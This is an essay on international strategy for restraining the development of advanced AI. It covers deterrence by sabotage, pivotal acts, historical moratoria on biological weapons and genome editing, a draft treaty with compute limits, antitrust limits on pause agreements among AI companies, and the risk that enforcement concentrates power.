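*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. The paper, by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for superintelligence, a rival could covertly disrupt its training runs, then attack its data centres' power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the major powers are already in roughly this position and should make it more stable by agreeing on what each step of escalation means and by building data centres away from cities.

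The proposal is an answer to the commitment problem. Fearon observes that a declining state would have no need to attack now if it could commit to fighting later instead of giving in to the rising state's demands. A believable threat of later sabotage would also remove the need to attack now, provided sabotage was still possible by then.

Sabotaging a rival's AI project differs from nuclear retaliation in its timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everybody can see, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival's AI becomes decisive, and nobody knows at what point that is. States would probably set different thresholds for acting, and if any one of them could stop a project, the most fearful state would decide for all of them. A threat to destroy data centres also gives their owners a reason to hide them, disperse them or put them under mountains. This would make a rival's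 progress harder to judge, so some state would panic sooner.

Sabotage would also have to keep working. If each act of sabotage has a 90 percent chance of delaying a project by six months, a ten-year delay would require 20 successes in a row, and the chance of that is about 12 percent. The threat of sabotage is more useful if it leads the states to an agreement before anyone has to carry it out.

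### Should the first project stop the rest?

Another proposal is that the first group to build a powerful AI it can control should use it to stop everyone else from building one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this a pivotal act. He argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that building a safe system achieves little if a careless group can build an unsafe one soon afterwards. His example is an AI that destroys the world's advanced AI chips, which he offers as a stand-in for something more practical.

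The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that such a plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. Other companies and governments have good reason to distrust a laboratory that intends to shut them down by force, so they have less reason to share safety research with it or to slow down. The plan could also damage the laboratory by driving away staff who don't want to take part and making the rest more secretive. Critch accepts that someone may need to stop dangerous projects, but he argues that the laboratory that succeeds first doesn't have to do it. It could instead show outsiders convincing evidence of the danger and help legitimate institutions to act.

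In the earlier example of two rivals deciding whether to rush, a race becomes more likely if one of them plans to disable every other project. If a developer learns that her rival has such a plan, and now thinks a world shaped by him would be a fifth as good as one shaped by her instead of half as good, she needs to be 84 percent confident that he will hold back before she does the same, up from 46 percent. The plan therefore also makes careless projects more likely, though it is meant to stop them.

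Yudkowsky's side can reply that governments may be too slow, especially if a second project is only months behind the first, and this is a real difficulty for Critch. But the leading laboratory would then have only those months to become confident that its AI was safe enough for an operation against the whole world and that it had judged everyone else correctly. If the AI failed partway through, governments might see the attempt as the start of a war.

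### When the first mover becomes the target

Rivals may attack a first mover out of fear, even if the first mover has no plan to stop anyone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and sees a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do about this risk. They worry that adversaries may expect powerful AI to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but a government that believed in it might risk even nuclear war to prevent what they call trampling, in which the United States uses the advantage to end that government's independence.

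A private AI company can cause the same fear, because other countries may see it as part of its home country's arsenal even if it has no military plans. Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power.

The obvious remedy is for the United States to promise not to abuse its power over other countries, but Patell and Guest give two reasons why the promise is hard to believe. First, the gains from breaking it could outweigh any ordinary penalty, and a state with overwhelming power would have little to fear from other countries' disapproval. Second, the people in charge could change, or change their minds, once dominance was within reach.

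The United States therefore couldn't prove its good faith just by making a sacrifice up front. Such a sacrifice is convincing only if a less sincere state would refuse to make it, and an aggressive United States would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it was still vulnerable. It would make the same sacrifice and wait. A better signal is something the United States gets back only if it keeps its promise not to trample others, such as assets held in escrow, though these would have to be worth more to it than domination.

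The United States would be more convincing if it removed the option of trampling altogether, for example by building AI systems that could not or would not help with it. Fearon similarly notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and an adversary would have to check the known systems and confirm that there were no secret ones. Even an AI that only did ordinary research might invent something the United States could use as a weapon.

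Patell and Guest are more hopeful when adversaries are unsure what they face. Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The combined risk is 10 percent. If the adversary would attack only at a risk above 5 percent, the United States has to lower the last figure from 40 to 20 percent, but doesn't have to prove that it is harmless. If the adversary were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the United States would have to lower that figure to 5 percent.

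Several modest measures together might be enough for that. Patell and Guest suggest sustained diplomacy, rules on how the government may use AI internally, and published specifications that require AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. The assurance also needn't be permanent, because an adversary that expects to catch up within a few years only has to believe that the United States will show restraint until then.

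## From one refusal to a shared rule

A first mover who refuses alone makes only her own turn safe. To lower the hazard at later turns, she has to change what other people want to do or what they can get away with. Her refusal sometimes does this when force would not. Rivals who were going ahead only out of fear of her can stop, and governments can turn her terms into law. Once most people refuse, anyone who still wants to go ahead has to work in secret, with fewer staff and suppliers.

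### Mutual restraint and the free driver

In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by what states must do to supply them. A stable climate depends on the combined efforts of all states, while stopping the spread of nuclear weapons depends on mutual restraint. For that, states have to agree on what not to do.

A single holdout does much more damage to mutual restraint than to a combined effort. If a country that produces 2 percent of the world's greenhouse gases ignores a climate treaty, the others can still cut the remaining 98 percent, whereas if one country ignores a ban on an irreversible step, the ban has failed for everyone. But a ban leaves less to negotiate, because countries don't have to pay for things like new power stations.

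Economists call someone who enjoys a public good without paying for it a free rider. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) describes the opposite problem. A free driver is the party that wants the most of a cheap intervention, and so sets its level for everybody. Weitzman's example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere to block about 1 percent of sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally and lowered temperatures by about half a degree for a year or two. Weitzman cites an estimate that offsetting this century's expected warming would cost about $8 billion a year, which many governments could afford.

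Suppose five countries with equal populations would like 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. If any of them can add particles and none can easily remove them, the world gets 1.5 degrees. One country is satisfied, and the other four get more than they wanted. Weitzman assumes that too much cooling is worse than too little. If each degree too much costs a country 3 and each degree too little costs it 1, the total losses are:

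| Who decides | Cooling | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| The keenest country alone | 1.5 degrees | 14.4 |
| A simple majority | 0.4 degrees | 3.1 |
| A three-quarters majority for any increase | 0.2 degrees | 2.5 |
| Nobody, because of a complete ban | 0 | 2.7 |

A small increase in cooling helps each country that wants more but hurts each of the others three times as much, so it lowers the total loss only if more than three quarters want it. Weitzman proves that a three-quarters rule finds the best level whatever amounts countries prefer, provided that each loses three times as much from too much cooling as from an equal shortfall. A quarter of the votes would be enough to reduce the cooling again. The ban does almost as well in this example, but if all five countries wanted between 1.2 and 1.5 degrees, it would be worse than letting the country that wants the most cooling decide.

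The free driver resembles the most optimistic actor in the unilateralist's curse, but sharing information would help less with free drivers, because countries that want different climates would still disagree even if they all had the same evidence. Weitzman admits that a world assembly with binding votes is almost surely a naive idea, and suggests agreeing on the voting rule before any country knows which side it will be on.

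No such assembly exists. In 2019 the United States, with support from Saudi Arabia, stopped the UN Environment Assembly from even assessing how to govern geoengineering, according to Legal Planet's *Should There Be a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* (2023). The countries in the UN's biodiversity treaty agreed in 2010 to a non-binding call for caution. Some academics have campaigned since 2022 for governments to promise never to use the technology, while the Legal Planet article argues for a moratorium that countries could later lift. Private companies are meanwhile pursuing the technology. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released balloons of sulphur dioxide and sold credits for the cooling. The Mexican government announced a ban after the company did this in Mexico. Stardust, a larger company, raised $60 million in 2025. No government has announced a deployment large enough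 to cool the planet.

There may be fewer possible free drivers than the cost suggests. Weitzman's claim that a medium-sized economy could act alone applies only if nobody opposes the deployment. Horton (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, argues that only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition. If so, an agreement between the two would remove most of the hazard, though perhaps not all of it. The 1963 treaty ended atmospheric nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but France continued them until 1974 and China until 1980.

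A country that objected to the cooling might also try to cancel it by warming the planet. In *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering*, Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2018) examine whether this ability would lead to conflict or cooperation. It could make the free driver more willing to negotiate, since acting alone would no longer guarantee the climate it wanted. But nobody could cancel the spread of a self-replicating organism in the same way.

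### Four attempts at a shared rule

In four cases, people who could have gone further publicly declined and asked others to do the same. One case was heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants can inherit.

| | Biological weapons | Recombinant DNA | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held back first | The United States, in 1969 | Eleven biologists, in 1974 | Scientists at a summit, in 2015 | Scientists working towards mirror cells, in 2024 |
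| Whether others followed | Most signed a treaty, but the Soviet Union cheated | Apparently all | Nearly all | So far, yes |
| How defection came to light | An accident and a defector | No known defection | A journalist, then the scientist himself | No known defection |
| How long it lasted | Over 55 years in the US, not at all in the Soviet Union | Seven months | Three years until the first births | About two years so far |

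The United States lost little when President Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969, before a treaty required it. His advisers thought the weapons unreliable, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American research might also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Britain had already abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s. Nixon set no conditions, and his decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

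The convention did not provide for routine inspections. Even before it took effect, the Soviet Union began expanding its programme under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some who worked on the programme later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. An unconditional refusal may therefore do little to reassure a rival who can't verify it.

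In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The US State Department said in 2025 that Russia and North Korea still had offensive programmes.

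The biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA asked for much less. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed his own experiment with DNA from a tumour virus. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer a few kinds of experiment until a conference could discuss them. The conference met at Asilomar, California, the following February and let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The field was small, much of it depended on public money, and scientists expected the wait to be short. Secrets were also hard to keep. When a California team broke the US guidelines that followed the conference, colleagues talked, and the journal *Science* reported the breach in 1977.

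The 2015 summit concluded that going ahead with heritable genome editing would be irresponsible until scientists had solved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A journalist had found the project in a register of clinical trials just before the announcement. Several American scientists had known about it for months without alerting the authorities.

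This violation strengthened the rule. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China made the practice a crime. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited it and none expressly allowed it. Pressure on the rule now comes from investors. In 2025, three American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, were working on editing embryos, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. The same year, three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium.

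Mirror life is the only one of the four cases in which scientists asked for a ban well before anybody could create the technology. In 2026 there was a partial American funding ban but no treaty, and no known project that would have violated one, so the two years without an incident have hardly tested anyone's restraint. Detection might be easier than for genome editing, because a mirror cell would require large amounts of mirror-image DNA and protein, which few laboratories can make. Suppliers would probably be the first to notice such a project, from its orders. Detection will become harder if these materials become cheap and common.

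The rules on biological weapons and genome editing did good because each violation caused limited harm. The Soviet programme did not start an epidemic, and the birth of three edited children (the third in 2019) does not commit anyone else to having more. But if a single violation could have caused an irreversible catastrophe, the biological weapons rule would have failed before the treaty took effect, and the genome editing rule within three years. Insiders knew about both violations long before the authorities did, so a stricter rule should make it safe and easy for insiders to report what they know.

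### How long policies persist

Some rules last because people stop thinking about them. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. Because chance largely decides close votes, he could use the rejected policies to estimate what would have happened to the passed ones if they had failed. A century later, just under 80 percent of the narrowly passed policies were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the rejected ones.

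Most of the rejected policies that eventually passed did so within the first few decades. After that, the gap between the two groups closed very slowly. Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters had come to like the policies more. The better explanation was that a policy gets unusual attention around the time of the vote, and few people care enough to change it afterwards. He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of American legislation and foreign referendums.

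This is encouraging for a first mover, because prevention requires the hazard to have a finite sum, which is possible only if the rule becomes safer with age. But policies that drew more news coverage before the vote persisted less, and a technology that could earn billions will keep drawing coverage. Persistence also seems weaker where politicians can bargain over the amount, as with taxes, because a diluted version of a rejected policy often passes later. A numerical limit on AI training might be easy to relax gradually for the same reason.

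A law can also stay in force while a government breaks it, as the Soviet Union did for nearly two decades. Inertia keeps bad rules in place as well as good ones. Many of the policies in the study existed, or didn't, for reasons unrelated to what voters now wanted.

### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which countries would not build superintelligence until people knew how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced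 the rule elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty would limit computing power because developers need thousands of specialised chips to train the most advanced models, and only a few companies can make those chips. It would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models. These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about four times the ban threshold for new runs.

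Countries would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore do modest work unobserved, but breaking the main ban would take years.

Verification would begin with finding existing chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, power consumption, tips and inspections, while officials tracked each new chip from the factory. Inspectors would then monitor how owners used the chips. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each government would assume the other was hiding some chips. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families and cancels any contract that would keep them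 silent. These protections fit the record of biological weapons and genome editing.

The draft's rule for surprise inspections looks too weak. An inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, and even so no country had requested one in the treaty's first quarter-century. The draft partly makes up for the veto by giving both countries all the monitoring data and leaving each free to use its own spies and satellites.

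### How better algorithms erode the limits

A fixed limit on computing power becomes looser every year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, the same rate as in the earlier example of a chip shortage. To keep the limit equally strict, inspectors would have to lower it at that rate. The 16-chip allowance would then shrink to one chip in two and a half years, and ordinary home computers would eventually exceed the limit.

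Carlsmith considers a rogue project that continues while the leader pauses. How soon it catches up depends on how fast algorithms improve during the pause.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | With 10% of the leader's computing | With 1% |
|---|---|---|
| To a third, as in recent years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| By half | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| By a third | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| By a sixth | 12.6 years | 25.3 years |

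Finding 99 percent of the world's chips instead of 90 percent doubles the time gained, but slowing research to the lowest rate in the table multiplies the time gained by six. A pause of decades would therefore need limits on research as well as chips. A ban on large training runs would slow research somewhat by itself, because researchers test new algorithms on the same chips.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, but exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They count about 5,000 researchers at the leading companies, so governments could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. The harder cases are a sudden advance or a new approach that needs few chips. The transformer, the design on which today's language models rely, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A handful of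 people with ordinary computers might make another such discovery, and monitoring data centres would not reveal it.

Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably be confident for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer, that nobody was building a world-ending AI. He doubts it could be confident for decades. A few years would still be useful, because the first years of extra safety research are likely to be the most productive.

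### Lifting the rule and leaving it

The 1974 moratorium ended with a scheduled conference. The proposed AI treaty has no end date and leaves open the exact conditions for lifting it. The suggested conditions are a research field with a years-long record of solving safety problems, agreement that the methods work, and protection against misuse. Any amendment would need the agreement of every Executive Council member. This rule would prevent the United States or China from weakening the treaty alone, but it would also let either country keep the treaty in force after the danger had passed.

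Carlsmith warns against demanding something close to proof of safety, because waiting has its own risks, as in the earlier example of an AI launch. He puts the background risk of other existential catastrophes at about 0.1 percent a year. Eventually, another year of waiting may reduce the risk from AI by less than that, even if some AI risk remains.

Someone also has to judge whether a new system is safe. Within one country, an AI company could show its methods to a regulator that doesn't compete with it, much as aircraft makers do. Carlsmith sees no neutral body that both the United States and China would trust with such secrets. An American company that submitted its safety evidence to an international panel would have to assume that Chinese officials would soon have its algorithms, and any secret Chinese project could then use them. An agreement to stop everything would avoid this problem,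 but would leave no agreed way to start again.

A country could leave the proposed treaty on twelve months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking machines. Even then, other members could attack any project it began. These terms are a response to North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, three years before it tested a nuclear bomb. But they also make leaving so damaging and risky that a cautious government might refuse to join. And a country that had decided to break the treaty would be unlikely to wait a year while inspectors removed its chips. The drafters mention one possible safeguard, a set of off switches that would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's clusters.

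### Agreements between companies

Companies could agree to pause sooner than governments could. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But in the United States, an agreement to pause might be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that competitors who agree to stop making a product are restricting output, which courts usually condemn without hearing any justification.

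A court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of competition law. Felstead thinks judges might treat the risk of catastrophe differently. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of lawsuits, triple damages and state prosecutors who needn't follow federal policy.

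The legal risk grows as companies bind one another more firmly to a pause. A company that decides on its own to stop after a worrying test runs little risk, because it has made no agreement. If several companies each sign a contract with the same auditor, who tells them all when to stop, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, though one company's failed test still halts another's work. If the companies promise each other to stop, they need notices, checks and penalties to trust one another, but those features also create the evidence that a prosecutor would need.

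A law that required every developer to stop at a given level of danger would solve the problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead doubts that Congress will pass one soon and suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance on which safety agreements they would accept. He doesn't want a general exemption, because companies could use one to hide ordinary collusion.

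### Enforcement and the concentration of power

Whoever can stop every dangerous AI project in the world has a great deal of power. Carlsmith considers this one of the main ways restraint could do more harm than good. Monitoring chips is already intrusive, and he thinks the surveillance needed to verify that nobody anywhere was improving algorithms would be much more frightening. The danger is greatest if one country enforces the rule through military dominance, or if all advanced AI development moves into a single project. A domestic regulator is less worrying because it can approve or forbid systems without owning any.

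Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving between one and ten people in control of it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is close and controllable. It is less convincing to people who expect several competing systems or slower progress, since they would be accepting worldwide surveillance to avoid a monopoly they don't expect.

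A democracy may also fear losing its lead over an authoritarian rival if it holds back. Carlsmith thinks advocates of a pause have been too quick to dismiss this fear. A treaty could in principle keep every country at its current level, but the country behind may use the time to catch up, especially if the two sides share research to prove their systems are safe.

He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do, and adding sunset clauses, under which powers lapse unless governments renew them. A sunset clause protects people from a permanent authority, but it also makes the rule much more likely to lapse. If a ban must be renewed every five years, and each renewal has a 90 percent chance of success, it has only a 35 percent chance of lasting 50 years. Freitas-Groff's results suggest that inertia keeps policies in place, but under a sunset clause, a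 ban ends if governments do nothing.

The treaty could put the expiry date on the surveillance powers and leave the ban in force until governments vote to lift it. Officials would have to justify each kind of monitoring at every renewal, and if a renewal vote failed, the ban would be harder to enforce but superintelligence would still be illegal. The ban could use Weitzman's asymmetric voting, in which loosening the limits takes a large majority but a minority can tighten them. Since the present draft requires unanimity, this change would also stop any single country from keeping the ban in place for ever.
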